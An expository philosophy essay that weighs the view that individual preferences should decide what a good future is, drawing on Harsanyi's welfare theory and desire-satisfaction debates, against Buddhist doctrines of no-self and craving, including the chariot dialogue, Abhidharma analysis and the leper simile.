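# The Buddhist no-self doctrine and the authority of individual preferences over the future

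## What does it mean to let preferences decide what a good future is?

Preference sovereignty is the view that what individuals prefer, or would prefer under better conditions, ultimately determines what is good for them and which future to bring about. Versions of this view appear in welfare economics, much of utilitarian ethics and several proposals for advanced artificial intelligence, including coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had grown wiser together. For more than two thousand years, Buddhist philosophers have taught two doctrines that are hard to reconcile with this view. One is no-self (*anattā* in Pali, *anātman* in Sanskrit), the doctrine that no lasting, independent owner or controller exists behind body and mind. The other is that suffering arises from craving, which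 implies that getting what they crave does not in itself make people live well.

The economist John Harsanyi stated the modern view plainly in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). He called it "preference autonomy": when we decide what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." He was arguing against two older kinds of utilitarianism. Hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham measured a person's good by pleasure and pain. Harsanyi replied that people want many things besides feelings. For example, someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased. The philosopher G. E. Moore measured a person's good by valuable states of mind, such as those of friendship or the appreciation of art. Harsanyi doubted that anyone could prove that people ought to pursue such states if they in fact pursue other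 things. He accepted that a person can want something bad for him, but only in the sense that the want conflicts with his deeper preferences.

### From individual wants to a social ranking

A person's utility function, U, assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. Harsanyi took these numbers from choices under risk, because the gambles people will accept show how much they want a thing as well as which thing they want more. He then asked what a moral judge's ranking of whole societies must look like under three conditions. Each individual's preferences are consistent in the way the theory of rational choice under risk requires; the judge's are too; and whenever at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, the judge ranks A above B. Harsanyi proved that only one form of ranking meets all three:

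W = Σ wᵢUᵢ

Here Uᵢ is the utility of person i, wᵢ is a positive weight, and W is the social value of the outcome. The proof relies on each person and the judge valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its possible results. Intuitively, a judge who considers only individual utilities can follow that rule only by adding them in fixed proportions. If the judge must also treat individuals alike, all the weights are equal.

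Suppose only two people, Maya and Tom, have a stake in a valley. It could stay farmland, become a town or go back to forest. Each scores these futures on a scale where 0 is a ruined valley.

| Future | Maya's utility | Tom's utility | W with weights ½ and ½ | W with weights ⅔ (Maya) and ⅓ (Tom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 9 | 1 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Town | 4 | 10 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Forest | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

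Tom's 6 for the forest means that he is indifferent between having the forest for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of the town and a 40% chance of ruin. With equal weights the town wins, even though it is Maya's least favourite of the three. Harsanyi reached the same result with a different argument. Someone with an equal chance of turning out to be Maya or Tom would have an expected utility of 7 from the town and less from any other option. If Maya's utility counts double, the forest wins and the town comes last.

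Before the formula can turn Maya's and Tom's preferences into a ranking, someone must decide how to weigh them, how to compare them and which to leave out. Equal weights come from a principle of equal treatment, not from the preferences themselves. The gambles fix each person's scale separately, so they don't guarantee that one of Tom's points is worth one of Maya's. Harsanyi's solution was imaginative empathy, in which the judge pictures himself in another person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing, and assumes that the two of them would otherwise react in much the same way. He conceded that no observation can test this assumption directly. He also excluded preferences that spring from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, arguing that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another.

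### Actual, revealed and informed preferences

Suppose the town's site floods every few years and Tom does not know it. If he did, his score for the town would fall from 10 to 5, the town's equal-weight total would fall to 4.5, and the forest would have the higher total. The answer therefore depends on whether the sum uses the preferences Tom has or those he would have if he knew about the floods.

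Revealed preferences are the ones an observer infers from a person's choices. Economists like them because choices, unlike feelings, are public. Actual preferences are what the person does prefer, which may differ from what their choices suggest. Informed preferences are what the person would prefer if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi described a man with pneumonia who asks for drug B because he wrongly believes it will cure him, when only drug A would work. His actual preference is for B and his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi wanted ethics and welfare economics to count informed preferences. In the 1977 essay he had drawn much the same distinction between "manifest" and "true" preferences, with true preferences also requiring careful reasoning and a calm state of mind.

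Harsanyi tested his view on the harder case of addiction. An addict may conclude after reflection that he would be better off without the drug and still take it whenever the urge comes. Harsanyi sided with the addict's considered judgement over his revealed preference. He also accepted the opposite judgement from an addict who had weighed the facts and decided to carry on. But he did not accept the preference of a neurotic who washes his hands dozens of times a day. He thought that preference was "spurious", the product of an inner compulsion contrary to what the person truly prefers. The hand-washer need not be wrong about any fact, so Harsanyi was judging desires here by whether they are really the person's own, which information alone cannot settle.

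### Three claims about preferences

People who say that preferences should decide what a good future is may be making one of three claims. The constitution claim is that a person's good consists in getting what they prefer. The evidence claim is that preferences are the best available evidence of a good that consists in something else. The fairness claim is that deferring to preferences is the fair way to act when people disagree about the good. Writers often conflate these claims, although the reasons for each are different and an objection to one may not affect the others.

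The constitution claim is the core of desire-satisfaction theory, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires come true. Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on this theory, stronger desires count for more, and a desire comes true when the desired state of affairs occurs, whether or not the person feels anything. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, Hare accepted the consequence that breaking a promise to a dying man harms his interests, even though he will never know.

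The theory is attractive because it is hard to believe that we can benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. It also fits the common reluctance to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give a person the lifelong illusion of having written a great novel or made peace between nations. Most people want to do such things, and the machine would only make them believe they had.

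Satisfying a desire does not always seem to benefit the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* discusses Derek Parfit's case of a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose each morning, with severe suffering if the dose does not come. On a theory that simply adds up satisfied desires, each dose makes the addict better off. One remedy is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, since most people would rather not be addicts. But a young man raised in a monastery may want to remain a monk only because he has no idea what other lives are like. Such cases motivate informed-desire theory, which counts only the desires a person would have if rational and fully informed.

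Other critics think the approach reverses the order of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing a line from Aristotle, objects that people want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing, and that wanting it is not what makes it worth doing. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, likewise denies that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, even rational, informed ones.

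In economics, the view that preferences are evidence of welfare is older than the view that satisfying them is what welfare consists in. Heathwood says that A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, still held that welfare consists in states of consciousness, and used what people would pay as an indirect measure of it. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and kept the preferences. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, in effect propose treating preferences as evidence again. On their account, economists don't need a theory of well-being. They need only assume that when people are looking after their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what serves them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them.

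This modesty is an advantage, since a hedonist, an Aristotelian and a Buddhist could all accept the claim. But the claim also depends on facts about human psychology. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, points out that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least more reliable than the alternatives. The claim also treats preferences only as evidence, which better evidence can outweigh, so it does not by itself give them final authority.

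Someone who makes the fairness claim can stay out of both disputes. If the hedonist, the Aristotelian and the Buddhist have to live under one government, a policy built on any one of their theories treats the other two as if their convictions about their own lives do not matter. Deferring to what each of them wants avoids this without first settling what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can consistently hold a highly elitist view of the good life and still forbid all paternalistic interference. A planner could also consistently believe that Tom's good consists in getting what he wants and still override his vote because she predicts his wants better than he does. Fairness gives less guidance when a choice made today will shape what later generations want, because each option would then produce people inclined to approve of it.

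### The Buddhist side

The Buddha taught in northern India in the fifth century BCE; many scholars now put his death around 405 BCE. Buddhists traditionally summarize his teaching in four noble truths: there is suffering, it has an origin, it can cease, and there is a path to its ceasing. The word for suffering, *dukkha*, covers both pain and the subtler way that experience shaped by craving fails to satisfy, so the first truth does not mean that every moment of life is painful.

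The second truth, which concerns the cause of suffering, contains most of the philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha* reconstructs its account roughly as follows. A human being is a collection of changing physical and mental elements. Ignorant of this, people identify with some of the elements as "I" and claim others as "mine". This produces attachments, in the form of desire and aversion, which reinforce the ignorance. Since the people who cling and the things they cling to are all impermanent, the process keeps producing frustration, and on the traditional view it continues through one rebirth after another. The path is training, including meditation, that replaces these habits of mind with a clearer view of how things are.

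Three bodies of Buddhist thought, developed over more than a thousand years, bear on preference sovereignty. The early discourses, which survive in Pali and in parallel Chinese translations, are presented as records of the Buddha's own teaching. Monks passed them on from memory for several centuries before anyone wrote them down. Abhidharma is the systematic philosophy that developed from about the third century BCE and reached its classical form by about the fifth century CE. Abhidharma philosophers analysed persons into momentary physical and mental events. They held that the everyday person is real only by convention, much as "chariot" is a convenient name for parts arranged in a certain way. Mahāyāna Buddhism emerged around the first century CE, and its classical Indian period lasted until about the eighth. Its ideal is the bodhisattva, who vows to reach awakening in order to free all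 beings from suffering, whereas the early discourses chiefly describe a path to one's own release.

These schools disagree with one another, and modern interpreters disagree about all of them. Some scholars point out that the Buddha denied only that any observable element is a self, and never categorically denied a self beyond experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, all classical Indian philosophers, Buddhist and non-Buddhist, took him to have denied the self outright.

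Buddhists have no agreed theory of well-being. In *Pleasure, Desire, and Welfare in Buddhist and Hindu Texts*, Framarin and Harris (2021) quote many warnings against desire but still conclude that much of the tradition may be compatible with a desire theory of well-being, though not committed to one. They conclude this partly because Buddhist authors distinguish harmful motivations from others that are harmless or even help a person towards liberation. Anyone making a Buddhist case against letting preferences decide what a good future is therefore has to specify which desires they mean, and cannot appeal to a single Buddhist doctrine of the good.

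One argument with deep roots in the Buddhist tradition challenges the idea that people's preferences have authority over their own good because those preferences are theirs. According to the no-self doctrine, no lasting self owns or controls them. If the line between one person's preferences and another's is only a useful convention, ownership alone cannot give anyone's preferences final authority.

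According to the argument from craving, many of people's wants come from grasping at pleasant feelings under the illusion that things and the self last. Satisfying these wants strengthens the grasping without removing its cause, so a future that gave people everything they craved could still be full of suffering.

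## What do Buddhists deny when they deny the self?

The Buddha argued against a particular idea of the self, the *ātman*, which many Brahmanical thinkers of his time believed in and whose traditions later fed into Hinduism. *The Self Illusion* (Barma, 2014) describes the *ātman* as each person's unchanging essence, an "unseen seer" behind all experience, and an inner controller. Few people who want preferences to settle the future believe in such a self. But the *ātman* was supposed to own a person's experiences and control what the person did, and in everyday thinking people still assume that something does both. Buddhist arguments against the self mostly try to show that nothing in a human being does either.

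The arguments start from the early discourses, where the Buddha sorts everything observable in a human being into five aggregates, or groups of passing processes. Form is the body, including the sense organs. Feeling is the pleasant, painful or neutral tone of an experience, before any wanting. Perception is the recognition of things, such as recognizing a colour as blue. Volitional formations are intentions, habits, wants and other states that move people to act. Consciousness is awareness of an object. Suppose that Tom, who wanted a town in the valley, looks at a drawing of its high street, recognizes what it shows, enjoys the sight and decides to vote for the plan. All five aggregates are present, and most Buddhists deny that there is also a self that has them.

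### The argument from control

Two of the best-known arguments come from the *Discourse on the Not-Self Characteristic*, traditionally the Buddha's second sermon, which he gave to five monks in a deer park near modern Varanasi. As Bodhi (2000), in *The Characteristic of Nonself*, translates it, the Buddha tells them that if the body were self, it would not lead to affliction, and one could have it as one liked: "Let my form be thus; let my form not be thus." He then repeats the point for the other four aggregates. In outline:

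1. If an aggregate were the self, it would not lead to affliction, and one could make it be as one wished.
2. Every aggregate leads to affliction, and nobody can make any of them be just as they wish.
3. So no aggregate is the self.

The list includes volitional formations, so the argument covers a person's wants and choices as well as their body and moods. People cannot change what they want just by deciding to. Harsanyi's addict concludes that he would be better off without the drug but still feels the urge to take it. When people do change a want, it is usually because of another want, which they did not decide to have either.

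An obvious objection is that a self could direct a person's life without having complete control over the body and mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Buddha also calls complete control an implausible demand, and it offers another reading. Many Indian philosophers held that nothing can act on itself, just as a knife cannot cut itself and a fingertip cannot touch itself. If so, a controller could never try to change itself. But people can want to change any of their aggregates, including their desires, so none of the aggregates can be the controller.

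This version no longer depends on complete control, but it is open to a different objection. Philosophers of the Brahmanical Sāṃkhya school agreed that no one ever observes a self. They reasoned that if people can exercise control over every observable part of themselves, something unobservable must be doing the controlling.

In *Buddhism as Philosophy* (2007), the philosopher Mark Siderits argues that the part of a person that exercises control on one occasion can be the part that comes under control on another. In the morning, Tom's wish to be healthy may defeat his desire for a cigarette. In the evening, his wish to fit in with his friends may defeat his wish to be healthy. A committee with a rotating chair works the same way. Each member can be overruled by the others at some meeting, and nobody outside the committee is in charge.

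Siderits's reply shows that a controller is unnecessary, not that none exists. But it greatly weakens the appeal to partial control, because limited and uneven control is what one would expect from parts that influence one another. Buddhists have to accept that kind of control anyway, since their path consists of training one's own habits. They deny that any part of the person always controls the others and is never controlled by them.

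### The argument from impermanence

In the second half of the discourse the Buddha asks the monks whether each aggregate is permanent. They say that it is not. He asks whether what is impermanent is suffering or happiness, and they answer that it is suffering. Is it fitting, then, to think of such a thing, "This is mine, this I am, this is my self"? They agree that it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the exchange to an argument that leaves out suffering, and adds a premise that the Buddha seems to take for granted:

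1. Anything that counted as a self would have to last permanently.
2. All five aggregates are impermanent.
3. There is nothing more to a person than the five aggregates.
4. So there is no self.

Readers who think the Buddha left room for a self beyond experience reject the claim that the aggregates are all there is. The encyclopedia answers them with a discourse in which he mocks people who posit an unseen seer to explain their awareness of their own thoughts. He compares them to a man who longs for the most beautiful woman in the world only because he thinks she must exist. The comparison is good evidence of what the Buddha thought about unobservable selves, but it is weaker as an argument, because people sometimes have good reason to believe in things they cannot observe.

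The demand for permanence comes from the belief in rebirth. A self was supposed, among other things, to make someone the same individual from one life to the next, so "permanent" here means lasting at least several lives. The Buddha rules out the body because it lasts for only one lifetime. He rules out mental states because each arises from contact between a sense and its object and ends when the contact does. Anyone who doubts rebirth can accept a self that lasts only eighty years, and a living body may last that long.

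Later Buddhists closed this gap with the more radical doctrine that everything with causes lasts only an instant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory of Two Truths in India* reports one of their arguments, which is that things perish by their own nature, without an outside cause, and so perish as soon as they arise. On this view, what looks like a lasting thing is a series of events that closely resemble one another. The doctrine covers all of nature, and someone can accept that thoughts and moods are fleeting without accepting that bodies are. The philosopher Kieran Setiya, in *The Philosophic Buddha*, holds that the word "I" picks out "a concrete human being". The impermanence of thoughts and feelings gives him no reason to change his mind, but he would have one if a human being were itself only a convenient way of grouping parts.

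### The chariot

The classic case for that view is in the *Questions of King Milinda*, a dialogue between a Greek king of Bactria and the monk Nāgasena. Oklahoma State University's *What is a Chariot?* reprints T. W. Rhys Davids's translation of 1890. Asked his name, Nāgasena gives it but adds that it is only "a designation in common use", with no permanent individual behind it. The king is astonished. If there is no such individual, who wears the monk's robes, and who meditates? If a man killed Nāgasena, would there be no murder? He goes through the hair, nails, teeth, bones and organs and then the five aggregates, asking each time whether this is Nāgasena. The monk says no to each of them, to all the aggregates combined and to anything outside them. The king accuses him of lying. Nāgasena asks how the king travelled, learns that he came by chariot, and questions him in the same way:

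1. No single part of the chariot is the chariot.
2. All the parts together are not the chariot.
3. Nothing apart from the parts is the chariot.
4. So "chariot" does not name a further thing. It is a term that people use when parts of this sort come together.
5. The name "Nāgasena" works in the same way for a body and five aggregates.

The king concedes too easily that all the parts together are not the chariot. Chadha and Nichols (2026) point out in *On the Ontology of Composites in Abhidharma Buddhism* that parts scattered across a field are not a chariot, but once somebody has assembled them into a vehicle that carries a king, the chariot seems as real as a tree or a house. To conclude that there is no chariot, Nāgasena needs the further premise that parts are real and wholes are not, but he never argues for it.

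Nāgasena may not originally have meant to conclude that there is no person. In *The Opening Debate in the Milindapañha*, Anālayo (2021) compares the Pali text with a Chinese translation that he takes to preserve an earlier version. In the Chinese, Nāgasena never says that there is no person. He asks whether the wooden parts are the chariot when someone has placed them "to one side", and the king can sensibly answer no. Nāgasena then quotes a discourse which says that the parts make a chariot when they are assembled, and "similarly it is for a person".

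Anālayo also finds the Pali version incoherent, because the king first protests that denying the person leaves no basis for morality, then goes through Nāgasena's parts and finds no person. This is weaker evidence of a later addition than the Chinese text is, since the king could be showing that Nāgasena's claim has an absurd consequence. But if Anālayo is right about the order of the versions, the simile began as an account of what a person is, and later Buddhists turned it into an argument that persons do not really exist.

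On either reading, the comparison rules out an owner. A chariot has wheels, an axle and a yoke, but no further item that they belong to. The comparison also answers the king's worries about robes and murder. He can still say that he came by chariot and that a man who killed Nāgasena would be a murderer, as long as he does not take the name "Nāgasena" to refer to something beyond the body and the aggregates.

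### What survives analysis

Abhidharma philosophers wanted a general rule for sorting real things from convenient names. Vasubandhu, who surveyed and criticized their views in the fourth or fifth century CE, gives one in his *Treasury of Abhidharma*. When a pot is smashed, nobody looking at the pieces still has the idea of a pot. Water can't be smashed, but someone who mentally removes its shape, colour and other properties loses the idea of water too. Pots and water therefore exist conventionally, while anything whose idea survives both breaking and the mental removal of properties exists ultimately. Hidalgo's *An Abhidharmic Theory of Welfare* cites Vasubandhu's own example of something that exists ultimately, feeling. However finely one divides a pain, one still has the idea of pain. Abhidharma philosophers called the simple elements that remain *dharmas*.

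Applied to persons, the rule gives this argument:

1. If the idea of a thing disappears when someone divides the thing, physically or in thought, then the thing exists only by convention.
2. When someone divides a person into bodily and mental events, the idea of a person disappears.
3. So persons exist only by convention.

The rule also gives two kinds of truth. An ultimately true statement describes simple elements and does not assume that anything else exists. A conventionally true statement treats a useful grouping of them as if it were one thing. Such a statement is still true. Vasubandhu insists that "there is a pot" is true "through the power of convention", in the translation in The Wisdom Experience's *The Two Truths in Indian Buddhism*. Hidalgo, who bases a theory of welfare on this picture, uses a car to illustrate why such groupings are useful. A mechanic can fix the fault if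 he tells her that his engine lights are on, but nobody would ever fix it if he tried to describe the millions of simple elements involved.

Talk of persons is useful in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker who is less likely to smoke if he thinks of the person with lung disease thirty years from now as himself, so there is less suffering overall. On the Buddhist account, the convention becomes harmful when people take it so seriously that they believe in an "I" that owns the whole series.

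Scholars disagree about whether failing Vasubandhu's test shows that a thing is unreal. Siderits reads Abhidharma philosophers as holding that no whole is real. Chadha and Nichols object that this would rule out conscious experiences, which are also wholes. The experience of seeing blue, for example, includes a feeling and an act of attention, among other parts. Philosophers who aim to end suffering can hardly deny that anyone's experiences are real. Chadha and Nichols argue that Vasubandhu instead counted a thing as real if and only if it has effects. An eye consists of many atoms, but he counts it as real because it helps to produce seeing. He rejects the person because nobody perceives one and nobody needs to infer one, since the senses, their objects and consciousness are enough to explain perception. He thinks "consciousness cognises" no more implies a person than "a bell rings" does.

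If this is right, the argument depends on whether the explanation without persons is complete. It may be complete for seeing blue, but it is harder to explain why Tom kept a promise he made ten years ago without mentioning Tom, although a Buddhist will answer that a chain of memories and intentions explains it. Chadha and Nichols also argue that Vasubandhu must accept that some mental wholes have effects beyond those of their parts. If so, he cannot dismiss a whole person merely for having parts. But even a person with effects of its own would be a changing product of bodily and mental events, not an unchanging thing that owned them.

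Philosophers of the Madhyamaka ("middle way") school, a branch of Mahāyāna Buddhism that Nāgārjuna founded around the second century CE, took the analysis further. Abhidharma philosophers thought that analysis ends with elements that have their own nature independently of anything else. Nāgārjuna replied that these elements also depend on other things, as a pleasant feeling depends on a sense organ and an object. He argued that whatever depends on other things has no nature of its own, so the elements exist only by convention too.

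Vasubandhu and Nāgārjuna disagree about what independence requires. Vasubandhu counts a pain as independent because it does not get its painfulness from smaller parts, even though it needs causes in order to occur. Nāgārjuna holds that nothing that needs causes is independent, and that there is no final list of what exists to contrast with everyday talk. The eighth-century poet and philosopher Śāntideva places ultimate truth beyond the reach of the intellect in the verse that Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 9.2* translates.

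The Abhidharma and Madhyamaka schools of Buddhism both deny the self, but they disagree about whether persons are less real than their feelings. In Abhidharma, a pain is more real than the person who suffers it, while in Madhyamaka both exist only by convention, so the person is no less real than the pain.

### The Buddhists who kept the person

Many Indian Buddhists thought these arguments went too far. The Pudgalavādins, or Personalists, held that the person (*pudgala*) is more than conventionally real. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pudgalavada Buddhist Philosophy*, the Chinese pilgrim Xuanzang's seventh-century report implies that about a quarter of India's Buddhist monks belonged to one Personalist school, the Sāmmitīya. Little of the Personalists' literature survives, so modern scholars have to reconstruct their view of the person from two poor Chinese translations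 and from other schools' summaries and criticisms.

The Personalists said that a person is neither the same as the aggregates nor different from them, and compared the two to fire and fuel. A fire cannot burn without fuel, and we describe it by its fuel, as a wood fire or a straw fire. Yet the fire is not the logs, and arranging logs does not make a fire the way arranging parts makes a chariot. Likewise, a person cannot exist in the world without a body and mind but is not simply a collection of bodily and mental events.

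They had moral and religious reasons for saying so. If nothing passes from one life to the next, it is hard to see who deserves the results of past deeds. And if seeking anything for oneself is a delusion because there is no self, seeking anything for others should be equally deluded. Yet the Buddha is supposed to have taught out of compassion.

Most Buddhist philosophers were not persuaded. They reasoned that two real things must be either identical or distinct. The person cannot be called either the same as the aggregates or different from them, and they took this as a sign that "person" is only a useful fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they also complained that nobody can state the Personalist view without paradox. If nothing can be said about how a person is related to the aggregates, then one cannot say that the relation is inexpressible either.

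The Personalists still matter to the argument about preferences because, if they were right, it would be more than a useful convention that Tom's wants belong to Tom. But their comparison of a person to fire does not bring back a self that stands apart from the person's wants and chooses among them, since fire does not control its fuel.

### Smaller selves

Several modern critics think Buddhists have refuted only an extravagant kind of self, not more modest ones. The philosopher Dan Zahavi defends a minimal self, which is just the first-person character of experience. When Tom has a toothache, he feels the pain as his own without having to work out whose it is. Zahavi and Shaun Gallagher, quoted by Barma, argue that experiences "must already be given as mine" before anyone can ask how they fit together into a life.

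Barma, drawing on the philosopher Miri Albahari, replies that the feeling of "mine" comes from identifying with mental events that are in themselves impersonal, and that people can lose it. The evidence would have to come largely from people who report having lost it, and such reports are hard to interpret because someone who remembers an experience in which nothing felt like hers still remembers it as something she went through. Zahavi may therefore be right that experience always has a first-person character. But that character belongs to each experience as it happens. It does not last from year to year or decide anything, so a Buddhist could accept it without accepting an owner or controller.

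Evan Thompson, in *Why I Am Not a Buddhist* (2020), objects to the inference that the self is an illusion because it is constructed. He agrees that there is no unchanging inner thing, but he thinks that living bodies, memories, language and relations with other people can build and sustain a real self. Money and marriages are also constructed, and people don't usually call them illusions.

Much of this is close to what Buddhists say about persons. Vasubandhu's conventional person is roughly a construction that is real enough to make promises but has no unchanging core. The remaining disagreement is partly about psychology. Many Buddhists believe that people ordinarily take themselves to be more than a construction, and that this mistake contributes to their suffering. In support, Barma cites Galen Strawson's description of people as experiencing themselves as a single, lasting mental thing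 that thinks, feels and acts. This description includes persistence and agency but not being unchanging or having complete control, so it only partly matches the self that the Buddha denied. If ordinary people have never believed in such a self, Thompson has the better argument, and the word "illusion" is too strong.

Setiya poses a dilemma. If the doctrine means that "I" refers to nothing, it might well change how people should live, but the arguments for it are not good enough. If it means only that people are not indivisible substances and have no inner chief executive, it is believable but has no bearing on ethics. The arguments from control, impermanence and composition support this second, modest reading better than the radical one. But whether the modest reading matters to ethics depends on which belief or theory it is used to challenge. It gives nobody a reason to stop fearing death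 if that fear never involved a belief in an inner executive. It does count against any theory that gives a person's choices special authority because a single inner chooser makes them.

Most Buddhists deny that there is a lasting, independent thing that owns a person's body and mind and has the final say over them. They accept that there are bodies, feelings and wants, and that some of these have limited control over others. They also accept persons as a convention that people have good reason to maintain. A Buddhist can say that Tom wants the town, that he voted for it after careful thought and that he owes Maya an apology for shouting at her about the forest. All of this can be true without a separate self that owns Tom's wants.

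## Why would getting what we crave fail to be good for us?

Even if no self owns Tom's wants, satisfying them might still be good. Buddhists doubt this for a separate reason. They trace a great many wants to craving (*taṇhā* in Pali, *tṛṣṇā* in Sanskrit, both of which also mean "thirst"), and they argue that satisfying a craving leaves its cause in place, so the craving comes back.

### From contact to clinging

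In *The Six Sextets*, an early discourse, the Buddha describes how craving arises. An eye, a visible object and awareness of that object come together, which he calls contact. Contact gives rise to feeling, and feeling to craving. The sequence is the same for the other four senses and for the mind, which Buddhists treat as a sixth sense with ideas as its objects. People can therefore crave something that exists only as an idea, such as a town nobody has built yet.

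Harris (2014), in *Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics*, uses the example of an apple. In outline:

1. A woman's eyes meet an apple and she becomes aware of its colour. This is contact.
2. The sight is pleasant, and she feels an impulse to reach for it.
3. All she has experienced is a series of brief sights, smells and touches. She takes them for a single lasting apple that could satisfy her, and she takes herself for a single lasting subject who could have it.
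4. She craves the apple.
5. The craving intensifies into clinging, and she sets out to get the apple. If someone else claims it first, she resents them.

The false belief in lasting things and a lasting self enters at the third step. Buddhists call this belief ignorance, by which they mean a deep-rooted habit more than an opinion. Someone may say that apples rot and people die, yet still reach for the apple as if neither were true.

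People also mistake the craving itself for a self. In *The Six Sextets*, the Buddha says they think of it as "This is me, this is my self." He answers, in a form of the argument from impermanence, that anyone can observe a craving arise and pass away.

Painful feelings lead to craving too. In Access to Insight's *Sallatha Sutta*, the Buddha compares an untrained person in pain to a man hit by two darts. The first is the bodily pain, and the second is the grief and worry that he adds to it. A trained disciple feels only the bodily pain. The untrained person also turns to sensual pleasure, because he knows no other escape from pain, and this strengthens his tendency to lust after pleasant feelings.

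Feeling need not lead to craving. An arhat, someone who has ended ignorance and craving, has the same senses as everyone else and enjoys the taste of an apple. But as Harris explains, he does not crave the apple, because he treats "apple" as a convenient name, like "chariot", and sees no lasting thing that could keep him satisfied. Buddhists thus do not object to pleasant feelings as such. In one discourse the Buddha claims that he can experience more pleasure in deep meditation than a king with unlimited access to sensory pleasures.

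### Three kinds of suffering

Buddhists traditionally divide suffering into three kinds. The first, explicit suffering, is ordinary pain, such as a stubbed toe, grief or embarrassment. Even awakened people have some of it. The early discourses describe the Buddha falling ill and getting a splinter in his foot. Buddhist authors disagree about whether an awakened person can also feel mental pain.

The suffering of change applies to pleasant feelings. Vasubandhu says that such feelings are agreeable when they arise and while they last, but painful when they change. On Harris's reading, the pain comes from craving for the pleasure to continue, so an arhat, who is free of craving, can see a pleasure end without grief.

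Conditioned suffering affects every experience an unawakened person has, including neutral ones. Each experience depends on a huge number of causes outside the person's control, so something painful could replace it at any moment. Each experience also helps cause later ones, many of them painful. Harris compares the instability to working for a company that keeps threatening to fire you, which is bad even on days when nothing happens.

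He illustrates all three kinds of suffering with a woman deciding whether to leave an abusive partner. Her friends can remind her how terrible the abuse was, which is explicit suffering. They can point out that the happy weeks always end in more abuse, which is the suffering of change. If she answers that the good times outweigh the bad, they can say that she never really enjoys the good times because she is always anxious about what will come next. This reply corresponds to conditioned suffering.

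The third reply is convincing partly because she could leave and have a better life. The same argument works for ordinary life as a whole only if people can free themselves from craving and are better off when they do. Someone who doubts either claim can agree that every happy evening is fragile and still think it well worth having.

### Faults in the world and faults in the mind

Buddhist authors criticize the pursuit of pleasure in two ways, which Harris calls object-related and subject-related. The object-related criticism is that the things people enjoy are hard to get, hard to keep and certain to end. In a poem by Aśvaghoṣa, from about the second century CE, the future Buddha turns away from a roomful of courtesans but admits that he would delight in such pleasures if there were no old age, disease or death. In another story, a former king named Bhaddiya repeats "what bliss" as he meditates,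 and the other monks who overhear him suspect that he is daydreaming about his old riches. He explains that as a king he had guards everywhere and was always afraid, and that he is at ease only now that he owns almost nothing.

As Harris points out, Bhaddiya might have slept soundly on his throne with invincible magical guards. Object-related drawbacks are faults in the world, and people can sometimes correct them with better medicine or safer streets. Someone who thinks a good future is one in which people get what they want can accept this whole criticism and treat it as a list of things to improve.

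The subject-related criticism is that craving cannot be satisfied whatever the world is like. Aśvaghoṣa writes elsewhere in the same poem that pleasures do not satisfy a man full of desires, just as firewood does not satisfy a fire in the wind. Other authors compare the pursuit of pleasure to a starving dog gnawing a bone with no meat on it, or to licking honey off a razor. Harris says that, by this reasoning, a roomful of courtesans whose beauty never faded would be the worst torment.

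Harris thinks both criticisms arise because we crave something permanent in a world where nothing is permanent. In everyday life we notice this when beauty fades or money runs out. But if everything lasts only an instant, as Abhidharma philosophers held, then whenever we crave, we crave something that doesn't exist, even when we seem to be enjoying ourselves. The object-related criticism needs only the ordinary fact that things end, while the subject-related one, explained this way, depends on the much more controversial doctrine that they last only an instant. Defenders of the subject-related criticism would do better to rely on what happens to people who indulge their cravings, as the Buddha does when he compares them to a leper.

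### The leper and the fire

In the discourse *To Māgaṇḍiya*, the wandering ascetic Māgaṇḍiya calls the Buddha a "destroyer of growth" for teaching people to restrain their senses. The Buddha replies that as a young man he had three palaces, one for each season, and spent the four months of the rains in one of them with female musicians, never coming downstairs. He says he has since lost his craving for such pleasures. He does not envy people who still pursue them, because he has found a delight that surpasses even the pleasures of heaven.

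The Buddha then asks Māgaṇḍiya to imagine a leper, covered in sores and eaten by worms, who tears off his scabs with his nails and burns his body over a pit of glowing embers. The burning makes his wounds fouler and more infected, but because they itch, it also gives him a little enjoyment. His family takes him to a doctor, whose medicine cures him. The Buddha asks whether the cured man would envy another leper he saw at a pit of embers. Māgaṇḍiya says he would not, because people need medicine only when they are ill.

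Suppose that two strong men seize the cured man and drag him towards the embers. Māgaṇḍiya agrees that he would struggle to escape because the fire is painfully hot. When the Buddha asks whether it has only just become hot, Māgaṇḍiya answers that it was always hot, but leprosy had impaired the man's faculties and given him a "skewed perception" of it as pleasant. The Buddha says that people who burn with craving have the same skewed perception of sensual pleasures. The more they indulge, the more they crave, though they get a little enjoyment from indulging. Neither he nor Māgaṇḍiya has ever heard of a king who found inner peace by enjoying such pleasures while still craving them.

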